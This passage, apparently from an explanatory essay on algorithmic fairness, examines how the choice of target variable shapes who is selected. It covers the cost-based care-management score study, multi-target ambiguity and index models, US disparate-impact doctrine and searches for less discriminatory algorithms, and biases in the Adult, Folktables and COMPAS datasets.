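If cost is the only outcome a developer has data on, leaving out some features may help. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, trained two models to predict cost, using an artificial dataset that the 2019 team had released to protect patients' privacy. One model used every available feature, and the other left out past costs, age, sex and race. At every program size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year, and selected more Black patients. If two people have the same diagnoses and one spent less last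 year, the full model correctly predicts that this person will spend less again, but the difference in spending is weak evidence of who is sicker. Because the researchers removed all these features together, the comparison does not show how much each one mattered.

That result does not rule out using race, which Obermeyer and colleagues argue in their *Playbook* can improve a model whose target is right. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) describes a case in which records of family history were less complete for Black patients. Adding race to the model corrected an underestimate of their risk and raised the Black share of the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%.

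### Whether doctors corrected the scores

UnitedHealth responded to the study by saying that the score was "just one of many data elements" and that the most important one was the doctor's knowledge of the patient, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. Doctors could have undone much of the bias if they had noticed which patients were sicker than their scores implied.

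Obermeyer and colleagues checked how human judgment affected the share of Black patients in the program. Only 1.3% of the sample enrolled, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. The researchers then simulated enrollment without that judgment by randomly drawing, at each score level, as many patients as had actually enrolled. In the simulation, 18.3% of enrolled patients were Black.

The researchers concluded that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. Even that may overstate the doctors' effect, since a difference of 0.9 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.83). If the hospital had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level, 26.9% of those picked would have been Black. If it had ignored the original scores and picked the patients with the most predicted conditions overall, 29.2% would have been. These comparisons do not isolate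 the doctors' judgment, because enrollment also depended on factors such as which practice a patient attended and whether their insurance was continuous, but they do show that having a doctor in the process was not enough to correct for the flawed target.

### Are diagnoses a fair yardstick?

The main evidence of bias is a count of diagnosed conditions, but a diagnosis also depends on access to care, as Obermeyer and colleagues accept in their *Playbook*. A patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis or a blood pressure reading.

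If unequal access to care is the only problem, the study probably understates the disparity. Suppose the records capture 90% of White patients' conditions and 80% of Black patients' conditions. The true averages at the enrollment threshold would then be 3.8 / 0.9 = 4.2 and 4.8 / 0.8 = 6.0, a difference of 1.8 conditions instead of 1.0. For incomplete records to account for the whole recorded difference, they would have to capture White patients' conditions only 3.8 / 4.8 = 79% as completely as Black patients', the reverse of what barriers to care would lead us to expect. This remains possible because Black patients made more emergency visits, which may have led to extra diagnoses, but they also made fewer outpatient visits. The laboratory results make this explanation less likely too, so the direction of the bias is much more certain than its size.

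Incomplete diagnoses are a greater problem for the remedy, because a model trained to predict diagnosed conditions will give low scores to people whose illnesses nobody has found. One organization that Obermeyer and colleagues advised faced this problem when it wanted to offer diet and exercise programs to people with poorly controlled diabetes. The usual approach would have treated everyone without a blood sugar test as healthy. The organization instead trained its model only on people who had been tested, applied it to everyone, and planned to send home testing kits to those with the highest predicted risk. In early results, people of color and residents of poorer neighborhoods were over-represented among those the model identified. The kits would show whether the model's predictions also held for people who had never been tested.

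*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy, 2019) also found that cost is a poor measure of need across racial groups. The researchers found racial bias in the health indicators of a nationally representative American survey, and care-management models trained on the survey inherited that bias. This is useful independent support because the data did not come from the hospital or the manufacturer, although the researchers built their own models and did not test Impact Pro.

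Other follow-up work reused the hospital's released data, so it does more to test methods than to confirm the original finding. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to detect the biased target and choose a fairer one from the same three. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) uses the data to study many possible targets together, which the next section covers.

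Researchers disagree about whether an ordinary validity check would have caught the problem. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026), a conventional evaluation would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured variable. That is plausible if the evaluation only tested whether sicker patients cost more across the whole sample. But the tests that Jacobs and Wallach adapted include discriminant validity, which requires testing whether cost also varies with something other than need, such as access to care. Comparing the costs of equally ill Black and White patients would have shown whether it did. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) consider bias from badly measured proxies harder to detect than other kinds, and the standard calibration test did miss it in this case.

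### Need is not the same as benefit

Even a perfect measure of illness would not show whom the program would help. Someone with six well-controlled conditions may gain little from a nurse's calls, while the same calls may keep someone with two uncontrolled conditions out of the hospital. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that finding the patients who would gain most is a question of cause and effect, and that health systems avoid this question by assuming that the patients with the greatest need will benefit most.

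*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) tests that assumption on five datasets from different fields. In most of them, people at higher risk gained more on average, but risk left much of the variation in benefit unexplained. When the researchers could estimate benefits accurately, choosing people by benefit always produced a larger total gain than choosing them by risk. This advantage shrank when they gave more weight to gains for people at high risk.

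A hospital could reasonably want to give that extra weight. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes services for unemployed people whose predicted length of unemployment was generally unrelated to how much the services helped them. It also notes that there are moral reasons to put the neediest first, even when others would gain more. The choice between need and benefit therefore depends partly on values, and more accurate data would not settle it.

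It is also uncertain how much care management helps anyone. Obermeyer and colleagues describe these programs as widely considered effective, but according to *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, randomized trials of complex care management have had mixed results. In the best-known trial, in Camden, New Jersey, 800 adults with repeated hospital stays and at least two chronic conditions received either usual care or intensive help after leaving the hospital. *Effectiveness of Social Needs Screening and Interventions in Clinical Settings* reports that the intensive help had no significant effect on readmissions within 180 days. That help lasted only one to three months, so the trial does not show that the program in Obermeyer's study was useless. But a Dutch team planning a new trial, the *Hotspotters Project* (2025), still thought there was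 little reliable data on what works for such patients.

The study measured unequal access to a program, so we cannot calculate how many illnesses or deaths equal access would have prevented. But uncertainty about the program's benefit does not justify using cost as the outcome. Using cost would be justified only if White patients gained more from the program than sicker Black patients with the same score, and UnitedHealth offered no evidence of that in its published replies.

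### The manufacturer's response

Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, told Fierce Healthcare that the big question was whether the fault lay in the tool or in how it was used, and noted that the study covered only one medical center. On the second point, the manufacturer's own data show that the pattern extended beyond that center. Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the company after finishing their analysis, and it repeated the work on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

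The company and the researchers then changed the target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Some improvement was to be expected, because the excess is a count of chronic conditions, which are close to what the new index predicts. The result shows that a developer can reduce the disparity with its existing data and methods, but not that hospitals received a corrected version or that more Black patients got care. When the study appeared, the researchers were still working with the company, without pay, on a version for general use.

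Burghard's question about use remains a good one, because the bias arose when a health system used predicted cost to rank patients by need. According to Government Technology, UnitedHealth said the study had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". A finance department could use such a model to forecast spending without disadvantaging anyone. Two organizations formulated the problem, the seller by choosing what to predict and the hospital by choosing what decision to base on the prediction, and each could consider its own part reasonable. In their *Playbook*, Obermeyer and colleagues imagine a hospital manager who calls such a product a "risk engine" and cannot say what it predicts, though the answer is in the seller's promotional material.

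The *Playbook* also reports label-choice bias in many other tools, and its team has found it far more common than bias from unrepresentative training data. Emergency departments, for example, rank arriving patients partly by how many resources they are likely to use, which varies with race and insurance. At one large medical center, doctors and nurses listed the critical conditions they would least want to miss, and the existing ranking caught these more often in White patients. The *Playbook* gives no numbers for how common label-choice bias is, and organizations that ask for help with bias may not be typical.

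### What regulators have done

On October 25, 2019, the day the study was published, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth. They told the company to show that Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or to stop using it. According to Fierce Healthcare, they called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not". The regulators do not appear to have published a finding.

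Later measures mostly dealt with related problems. In November 2022, the same financial regulator required health insurers to answer questions about how they measure disparities in health outcomes (HSF Kramer, *NY DFS issues industry letter on health outcomes and disparities*, 2022). Its guidance on artificial intelligence concerns how insurers decide whom to cover and what to charge (Gaul and Potesky, *What's In NYDFS Guidance On Use Of AI In Insurance*, 2024), not how patients are chosen for extra care.

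Jain, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, collected views from 42 respondents for the federal agency that funds research on health-care quality. Respondents thought that health algorithms could be biased whether or not they included race, and that bias could enter at every stage of development and use. In October 2025, Blumenthal, the senior Democrat on a Senate investigations panel, wrote to UnitedHealthcare about algorithms again, but *Letter from Ranking Member Blumenthal to UHC* (2025) was about insurers denying care that patients had requested. Care-management scores affect patients less visibly, because someone the model ranks too low receives no refusal and may never learn that the program exists.

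## Comparing several defensible targets before choosing one

Validity tests can rule out a poor target, but they may leave several defensible ones. A hospital that wants to offer extra care could predict avoidable hospital costs or the number of chronic conditions that will flare up. A lender has to decide how many months of missed payments count as a default. Each choice favors somewhat different people. Before choosing a target, a team can find out how many people's outcomes depend on the choice, and who those people are.

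### Equally accurate models of one target

Even a team with a single target usually has a choice of models. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) imagine ten people and a problem on which no model can get below a 10% error rate. There can be ten models with that error rate, each wrong about a different person, which is the simplest form of multiplicity. In larger populations, equally accurate models can also select different proportions of men and women.

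Watson-Daniels and colleagues, in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, adapted the idea to programs with a fixed number of places, κ. They start with the most accurate model they can train, h₀, and write L(h) for a model's total error. In their tests, this is the sum of the squared differences between the model's predictions and the recorded outcomes. A model h belongs to the set of good models if

L(h) ≤ L(h₀) + ε,

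where ε is the extra error that the team will accept. Each model ranks all the candidates, and the κ people with the highest predictions get the places. *Top-κ ambiguity* is the share of the people chosen by h₀ who would lose their place under at least one other good model:

ambiguity = (number of people whom h₀ ranks in the top κ and some other good model does not) / κ.

Earlier measures of multiplicity did not fix the number of places, so two models could seem to disagree about many people only because one selected more. Fixing κ keeps the number of places the same, so each person who gains a place under one model replaces someone selected by the other.

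### Weighing several targets

If several targets are reasonable, a mixture of them is arguably reasonable too. Watson-Daniels and colleagues call a weighted sum of predictions an *index model*. The team trains a separate model for each of K targets and puts the predictions on a common scale, for example by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Each person's score is then

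score = α₁ŷ₁ + α₂ŷ₂ + … + α_K ŷ_K,

where ŷ₁ is the prediction for the first target, and so on. The weights α are zero or more and add up to 1. Putting all the weight on one target gives the ordinary model for that target. The method of rescaling affects the results, so the team has to justify that as well as the weights.

Allegheny County already uses a score of this kind to decide which homeless people to house first. Its tool adds up the predicted chances of three events in the next year: inpatient mental health care, a jail booking, and four or more emergency room visits. A team can instead combine the recorded outcomes and train one model to predict the combination. With linear regression the two methods give identical scores, but with other kinds of model they may not.

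*Multi-target ambiguity* is the share of all candidates who would get a place under some weights but not under others. Suppose a program has two places and four candidates, whose predicted cost and health need are already on a common scale.

| | Cost | Health need | Score with 50% weight on cost | Score with 80% weight on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.90 |
| B | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
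| C | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| D | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| Places go to | A and B | A and C | A and C | A and B |

A has the highest score whatever the weights, and D always scores lower than C, so A always gets a place and D never does. The other place goes to B or C. If w is the weight on cost, then

B's score = 1.0w − 0.4(1 − w) = 1.4w − 0.4,

C's score = 0.2w + 1.2(1 − w) = 1.2 − w.

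B overtakes C when 1.4w − 0.4 > 1.2 − w, which means w > 2/3. The decisions for two of the four people therefore depend on the weights, so the multi-target ambiguity is 50%.

The weights can also create or remove a difference between groups. Suppose A and B are men and C and D are women. The program takes one man and one woman if less than two thirds of the weight is on cost, and both men if more than two thirds is. If B and C were both women, the weights would still determine which of them got help, but not how many women did.

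Watson-Daniels and colleagues call people like A and D *stable points*. The program can tell D that no acceptable weighting would have led to a different decision, which is a strong justification for turning D down. It cannot say that to whichever of B and C is turned down, so it owes that person a reason for the weights. Watson-Daniels and colleagues suggest that if only a small share of the places go to stable candidates, the organization should think harder about its choice of model, or may become less willing to use one at all.

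Comparing the targets one at a time can miss some of the people affected. If a program has one place and three candidates score (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1.2, 1.2) on two targets, the third candidate loses under either target alone but wins when the first target has between 40% and 60% of the weight. To avoid missing such people, Watson-Daniels and colleagues use optimization to find each person's best and worst rank across all possible weights.

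### How much the target mattered in the health data

Watson-Daniels and colleagues tested their method on the synthetic data released with the care-management study, so their results are not measurements of actual patients.

Using the same three targets as the original study, they found much the same pattern among the 3% of patients with the highest scores. The choice of target changed the Black share of this group by more than 10 percentage points, but changed the share of costs or illness the group accounted for by less than 5 points.

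They then searched for the weights that put the most Black patients in the top 3%, and checked the result on patients they had not used in the search. The best weights were 5% on total cost, none on avoidable cost and 95% on chronic conditions. They describe this index as a possible "best of both worlds" because it also covered each of the outcomes reasonably well. But the index is very close to a model that predicts chronic conditions alone, so this example gives little reason to mix targets.

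Combining two targets can help more when they err in opposite directions. In another experiment, Watson-Daniels and colleagues invented a protected group made up mostly of middle-aged patients. One target favored younger patients and the other could favor older ones. Neither selected many people from the group, but an index combining the two targets did. However, the researchers chose the index's weights to raise the group's share, and nothing in the experiment made middle-aged patients sicker or more likely to benefit.

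They also measured ambiguity on a smaller version of the data. As they accepted less accurate models, ambiguity leveled off slightly above 2% with total cost as the only target and just above 1% with chronic conditions. Across all three targets, it was nearly 5%. They concluded that decisions can vary more with the choice of target than with the choice among good models of one target.

That conclusion is probably right, but the figures are hard to compare. Ambiguity for one target is defined as a share of the selected patients, while ambiguity across targets is defined as a share of all patients. If 1,000 patients competed for 30 places, 2% of those selected would be less than one person, while 5% of all patients would be 50 people. So the gap may be much wider than the one between 2% and 5%, though a proper comparison would also count the unselected patients whom another good model of the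 same target would select.

The 5% could also be too high for a hospital that has already tested its targets, because it covers every possible weighting, including one that puts all the weight on total cost. A hospital that ruled out that weighting would have fewer ambiguous patients. In the four-person example, limiting cost to at most half the weight would settle the choice in favor of C.

Programs with more places filled a larger proportion of them with the same patients whatever the weights. When the index selected 10% of patients, that proportion was more than half. In a sample of 1,000 patients, the hospital could therefore fill more than 50 of its 100 places without agreeing on the weights, and spend its time deciding who should get the rest.

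### Tools for comparing targets

Most software for detecting bias takes the target as given. *FairTargetSim* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2024) presents a free simulator that lets people change it. The user imagines building a hiring system based on cognitive tests and defines a good employee twice, each time using sliders to set how much five traits matter: memory, processing speed, reasoning, attention and restraint. The tool then trains a model for each definition and compares the gender, age, education and nationality of the applicants each model selects. It also shows each model's error rates and how it ranks particular applicants.

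The test results come from real people, but the employees are imaginary. The tool computes a weighted average of each person's scores, takes the top 15%, and randomly picks 100 of them to label as "good" employees. It therefore shows how a definition affects who gets selected, but not whether either definition finds people who do the job well. Because the labels are partly random, two models could also differ somewhat by chance. A user could gauge this difference by giving both models the same slider settings.

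Gala and colleagues say that different definitions often greatly change who is selected. They suggest that a real employer could replace the sliders with its own measures, such as time to promotion, length of stay or sales, or with several managers' judgments, and try different weights. That would be more informative because the employer would be comparing outcomes it cares about.

They had not tested whether the simulator improves decisions, and they listed user studies as future work. The nearest evidence is Guo and colleagues' experiment, in which students chose more relevant targets when a tool displayed relevance as well as performance. That experiment did not measure fairness, and a tool that displays group shares could affect people differently. They might notice a bad target, or they might choose a target because its shares look the most acceptable.

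### What American law means by an alternative

American discrimination law has a concept for a better option that an organization should have taken. Under the doctrine of *disparate impact*, which covers employment, housing and credit, a practice can be illegal without any intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court first set out the doctrine in 1971, in a case about an employer whose education and testing requirements excluded a disproportionate number of Black workers.

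A case has three steps. In lending, for example, a rejected applicant first shows that the lender approves members of one group less often. The lender can then defend its model by showing that it serves a legitimate business purpose, such as predicting default. Even if that defense succeeds, the applicant can win by pointing to a *less discriminatory alternative*, another practice that would serve the same purpose with a smaller disparity.

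Courts agree that the alternative cannot be merely hypothetical, but they disagree about how good it has to be. Some require it to be equally effective, and others only comparably effective. In 1989 the Supreme Court took the stricter view and treated cost as relevant, but Congress overrode that decision two years later without saying clearly what should replace it. Black and colleagues infer that an alternative need not perform identically and may cost the defendant something.

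### A better model or a different task?

It is unclear whether a model with a different target can count as an alternative. Black and colleagues require a less discriminatory algorithm to match the original on whatever measure the developer trained it to optimize. Taken strictly, this rules out most changes of target, because a model trained to predict something else will usually do worse at predicting the original outcome. Yet they also list changing the target as a way to find such algorithms, and suggest that a lender compare models that define default as 12, 16 or 20 weeks without payment.

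The lender could not compare those models by accuracy alone. Suppose 10% of borrowers go 12 weeks without paying, and 4% go 20 weeks. If the lender predicted that nobody would default, it would make the same loans under both definitions, but its accuracy would be 90% under the first and 96% under the second. To compare the targets, it would need a measure that does not depend on either definition, such as the money it loses on the loans it approves using each model.

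In Black and colleagues' other example, researchers found that recommended tax audits shifted from lower-income and Black taxpayers towards richer and whiter ones when a model predicted how much tax people had failed to report, instead of whether they had failed to report any. If the tax authority mainly wants to recover money, predicting the amount may serve its purpose better. But audits of complicated returns cost more, so the better target could depend on whether the authority measures the total it recovers or the amount per dollar spent.

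In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) assume a fixed target to keep their analysis clear. They note that in a real lawsuit a plaintiff could also argue that the defendant's target was flawed. Watson-Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work on multiplicity treated a new target as a new task, but argue that the hospital's real task is to allocate places. On this view, models that predict different targets are alternatives if they are similarly helpful for allocating places.

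This broader view fits the legal test better, because the test depends on what purpose the practice serves. In the care-management study, the model that predicted chronic conditions was clearly worse at finding expensive patients, but almost as good at finding those who would have avoidable emergencies. A court would reject this model as an alternative if it accepted "predicting cost" as the hospital's purpose, but might accept the model if it took the purpose to be preventing emergencies. Much of the dispute would therefore be about how broadly to describe the goal, which is also where problem formulation begins.

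In the draft paper *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) makes a related argument about the common claim that fairness reduces accuracy. If the target is biased, a fairer model may look less accurate but better identify what the organization cares about. A real trade-off may remain even with a good target, and Cofone accepts that one can arise in some situations.

A plaintiff who proposes a new target may also struggle to prove that it would reduce a disparity. Black and colleagues observe that this can be especially hard to prove when the alternative involves a wholly different method. A rejected applicant who thinks a company should have predicted customer satisfaction instead of sales would need satisfaction ratings, which the company may never have collected.

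### Should developers have to search?

In the usual version of the three-step test, the plaintiff has to find a less discriminatory alternative. Black and colleagues think this makes little sense for algorithms. Applicants rarely have the data, money or computing power to build a rival model, while developers already train and compare many models. Developers who look only at accuracy are unlikely to find a less discriminatory one by chance. Black and colleagues therefore propose that a company defending a model should have to show that it made a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives before using the model.

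Black and colleagues find some support in existing law for a duty to search for better algorithms, though no court had ruled on such a duty when they wrote. A few courts have held that defendants must show that no less discriminatory alternative was available, but the federal housing department's 2013 rule required plaintiffs to show that one was.

They would require a company to obtain or estimate data on its applicants' group membership, test its model before and during use, look for alternatives, and explain why it stopped looking. How much it should spend would depend on the size of the disparity and on good practice in its industry.

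There is evidence that such searches can work. Upstart, an online lender whose model used information about borrowers' education, agreed to independent monitoring after civil rights groups raised concerns. The monitor found that the model disadvantaged Black applicants, and identified several alternatives that reduced the disparity while performing comparably. In another case, a company that tests lending models found no suitable alternative in 100 attempts but found some in 300. Both searches were for better models of loan performance, so they are weaker evidence that searching across targets would help.

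A longer search also makes it more likely that an apparent improvement is luck. Laufer and colleagues show how misleading the results can be when someone judges a rule only on existing records. Suppose that 60 of a lender's 100 past borrowers repaid their loans, and the lender now has 100 new applications. A rule that approves the 60 people who repaid and all 100 new applicants makes no mistakes on the old records and approves every group of new applicants at the same rate. It meets both numerical requirements for a less discriminatory algorithm, but it is useless because it can't distinguish new applicants who will repay from those who won't.

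Laufer and colleagues point out that no sharp line separates that rule, which nobody would propose in court, from ordinary models that fit past data too closely. Developers usually guard against this by testing a model on records they did not use to build it, but by the time of a lawsuit both sides have seen all the records, and the lender does not know whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court has to judge how an alternative would perform in future, and so needs a standard of reasonableness as well as numbers. Much greater complexity than the original is one sign that a proposed model is unreasonable.

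A company concerned that it could go on searching forever can use the stopping rule in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), under which it keeps training models only while it can expect another one to reduce the disparity by a worthwhile amount. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding a model with a smaller disparity and no loss of performance can require an impractical amount of computation in the worst case, but they do not expect this to be much of an obstacle in practice. When they generated alternative models at random, some had smaller disparities on new data, occasionally with no loss of performance.

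These methods assume that everyone agrees on what the models should predict. A company that also searches across targets first needs to decide how to judge whether a new target serves its purpose equally well. Otherwise it could reduce the disparity by predicting something less useful.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

When Black and colleagues made their proposal, several federal regulators were telling companies to look for less discriminatory alternatives. By late 2026, much of the federal government had turned against disparate impact altogether. In June, the Transportation Department said it was rescinding part of its disparate impact rules (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026).

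In July, the Education Department stopped treating school policies as discriminatory when they disproportionately but unintentionally harm one group (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, following the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and other agencies (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

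Some of these changes are being challenged in court or are not yet final. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that a second lawsuit seeks to overturn the consumer bureau's rollback of protections against lending discrimination. The federal employment regulator has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintentional discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

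The doctrine remains law when an agency stops enforcing it. In employment, Congress wrote the test into the Civil Rights Act, so rejected applicants can still sue. But they would have to find and pay for an alternative model themselves, and Black and colleagues proposed a duty to search because of this difficulty. Companies also have less reason to look for alternatives when fewer regulators ask about them.

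The Supreme Court may change the law further. On October 19, 2026, it agreed to hear a case about race in middle school admissions (ABC News, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, 2026). The Court will decide what evidence people need to claim that an admissions policy is racially discriminatory when the policy does not mention race (Law360, *Supreme Court To Tackle Admissions Bias Circuit Split*). The case concerns schools, but Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that it could also affect how disparate impact works in employment.

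### Choosing a target for its group shares

A developer who is free to choose among targets could try them all, see which one gives the group shares they want, and then invent a reason for choosing it. In the four-person example, the second place goes to a woman if cost gets 60% of the weight and to a man if it gets 70%, and either number would sound moderate. Watson-Daniels and colleagues' program makes this easy, because it can find the weights that give a group the most places or the fewest.

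An employer could use the same freedom to exclude a group through a neutral-looking target, and a school could use it to increase one group's share at another's expense. Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, argues that both the left and the right favor some forms of discrimination against Asian students. The Federal Trade Commission objects more broadly that disparate impact doctrine effectively requires companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

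Black and colleagues would reply that a developer can compare finished models by group without using race to train any of them, and they think this should not count as intentional discrimination. The chosen model then applies the same rule to everyone, whatever their race. Critics can answer that the developer still adopted the rule partly for its racial effect. Better measurement will not settle that disagreement, but it matters a great deal whether the rule also serves the organization's purpose. A hospital that predicts chronic conditions instead of cost has a medical reason to do so, even if the change has no effect on the racial mix of its patients.

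A team can make this kind of reason more credible by committing to it early. Before looking at any group results, the team would write down its goal, the targets it considers acceptable, the range of weights it would allow, and its reasons for each. It would also decide how to choose among the remaining options, for example by taking the one with the smallest disparity. It would then compare group shares and check its final choice on new data. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) makes the related point that developers who can choose among equally accurate models may have a responsibility to justify their choice.

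In the four-person example, the hospital might decide in advance that health need should have at least half the weight, because the program exists to help sick people. C then gets the second place under every permitted weighting. If the hospital could only justify giving cost 50% to 80% of the weight, the place could still go to either B or C. It would then have to use its tie-breaking rule or have a nurse assess them both.

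This procedure limits manipulation but does not prevent it. A developer may already know from published research which target favors which group, and write its reasons accordingly. People outside the team could help by reviewing the list of targets before anyone trains a model, especially if they include members of the affected groups. The commitment also has to allow for honest mistakes, since teams often discover a target's faults only after working with it, as the essay-scoring team did. One compromise is to let the team add or drop a target later, but only if the reason relates to the original goal and the team discloses which group results it had already seen.

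A developer who refuses to look at group shares still has discretion over the target. Nobody has shown that the maker of the care-management model chose cost as the target for its effect on Black patients, but the choice still put them at a disadvantage. If the company had first listed its acceptable targets and then compared them by race, it could have noticed that disadvantage.

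## Reusing a dataset collected for another purpose

A hospital can compare several targets because it has its patients' records. Researchers who develop methods for making models fairer seldom have such access, so most test their methods on a few public datasets that other people assembled. Each dataset has a customary target variable, and researchers usually adopt it along with the data, a practice Guerdan and colleagues call piggybacking. The available data have therefore influenced what fairness researchers study, as well as what companies predict.

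### How $50,000 became a standard test

Adult, the most popular of these datasets, describes 48,842 people who took part in a US Census Bureau survey in March 1994. The Bureau uses the survey to estimate employment and unemployment. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker extracted some of the records and donated them to a public repository in 1996 so that researchers could test learning algorithms on socially relevant data. Their target variable was whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. *Algorithmic fairness datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) calls this task contrived because predicting income from facts such as age, schooling and occupation seems to have little social use.

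Fairness researchers were using Adult by 2009, partly because it records sex and race. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 300 fairness papers had used it. But the public file records only whether each person's income was above $50,000, not the income itself, so researchers could not use it to check how much their results depended on that threshold.

Ding and colleagues therefore rebuilt the dataset from the original survey. Adult's documentation did not specify which census product the records came from, and the survey had more than 400 variables that might correspond to Adult's 15 columns. They tested candidates one at a time and, with two exceptions, kept a variable only if every row in Adult still had an exact match in the survey. Their version covers 49,531 people and includes their incomes.

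In 1994, $50,000 was a high income, especially for Black people and women.

| | Everyone | Black people | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share earning less than $50,000 | 76% | 88% | 89% |
| Accuracy of a standard model | 85% | 91.4% | 92.7% |
| Gain over predicting "less" for everyone | 9 points | 3.4 points | 3.7 points |

The model is more accurate for Black people and women than for the whole sample, although models often do worse for historically disadvantaged groups. But a rule that predicted a low income for everyone would be correct for 88% of Black people and 89% of women. The model's high accuracy for these groups is mostly a result of the income threshold Kohavi and Becker chose.

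The threshold also affects how unfair a model looks. If Sₐ(t) is the share of group a that earns more than t dollars, then a perfect model has a gap in selection rates of

Sₐ(t) − S_b(t).

This gap is zero if t is so low that everyone earns more than t, or so high that nobody does. In between, it can be large. Two researchers who choose different values of t could therefore study the same people with equally good models and report very different gaps.

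Ding and colleagues trained models at thresholds from $6,000 to about $70,000. At each threshold, they tried three common ways of equalizing selection rates: altering the data before training, constraining the training, and setting a different cut-off for each group afterwards. Equalizing the rates reduced accuracy much more at thresholds near $25,000 than near $50,000. One likely reason is that few people in any group earn more than $50,000, so equalizing the rates there changes fewer predictions. Researchers who tested a method only on Adult, which uses the $50,000 threshold, would have underestimated how much accuracy it loses at a more typical income.

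### Replacing Adult

Ding and colleagues also made new datasets from a larger census survey, which is mandatory and goes to about 3.5 million households a year. Their software, Folktables, offers five prediction tasks: whether someone earns more than $50,000, has public health insurance, lives at the same address as a year ago, has a job, or commutes for more than 20 minutes. Each task has 255 datasets, one for each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018.

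A result from one dataset can be a poor guide to another, as the state data show. Altering the data before training reduced the gap in selection rates by 10 percentage points in some states and by almost nothing in others. Setting separate cut-offs reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. A model with equal selection rates in the state where it was trained could have unequal rates elsewhere. Results varied less between years than between states. Models trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate by 2018, but their gaps hardly changed.

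The new income task keeps the $50,000 threshold so that it can replace Adult, although researchers can choose other thresholds. The question still changed, because about 24% of people earned more than $50,000 in 1994, compared with about 37% of those in the 2018 data. Ding and colleagues report that the difference in true positive rates between White and Black people rose from 11.5 percentage points in the 1994 data to 14.8 in the 2018 data. They conclude that larger and more recent datasets do not necessarily reduce disparities. That warning is reasonable, but their own experiment with thresholds suggests that some of the increase could come from the change in the share of people earning more than $50,000.

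### Arrests as a stand-in for crime

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica analyzed the tool's 2013 and 2014 scores for people in Broward County, Florida. It matched the scores to court, jail and prison records by name and date of birth, and found that the tool had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for White ones. Critics replied that the scores were calibrated, and the dispute prompted much of the research on the conflict between calibration and equal error rates.

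ProPublica collected the data to check one existing tool. Other researchers then used it to train and compare new models, many of which predict whether police will arrest someone again within two years.

The data contain an error that affects this target. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied its two-year cut-off only to people without a new arrest. Suppose 1,000 people have two full years of records, and police arrested 400 of them again. Another 500 people entered the system later, and police arrested 100 of them again before the records end. If an analyst keeps those 100 but drops the 400 later entrants without a new arrest, the re-arrest rate rises from 40% to 500/1,100, or about 45%.

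Correcting this mistake would still leave a more basic problem, because police do not make an arrest for every crime. Racial minorities tend to face a higher risk of arrest, especially for drug and traffic offenses, which police find largely through their own patrols and stops. Some researchers consider arrests for violent crime a more reliable measure, partly because police have less discretion over whether to make them.

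*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examines about 3.5 million violent incidents, each with one offender and one victim, that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Police made an arrest in 56% of the incidents with a White offender and 42% of those with a Black offender.

Much of this difference came from where the incidents happened. In Memphis, for example, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest and 57% of the offenders were Black. Police in each area arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates, but across the two areas combined, the rate for White offenders was 15 percentage points higher. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may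 be less willing to help them. The data cannot show which explanation is right, and they leave out crimes that nobody reported.

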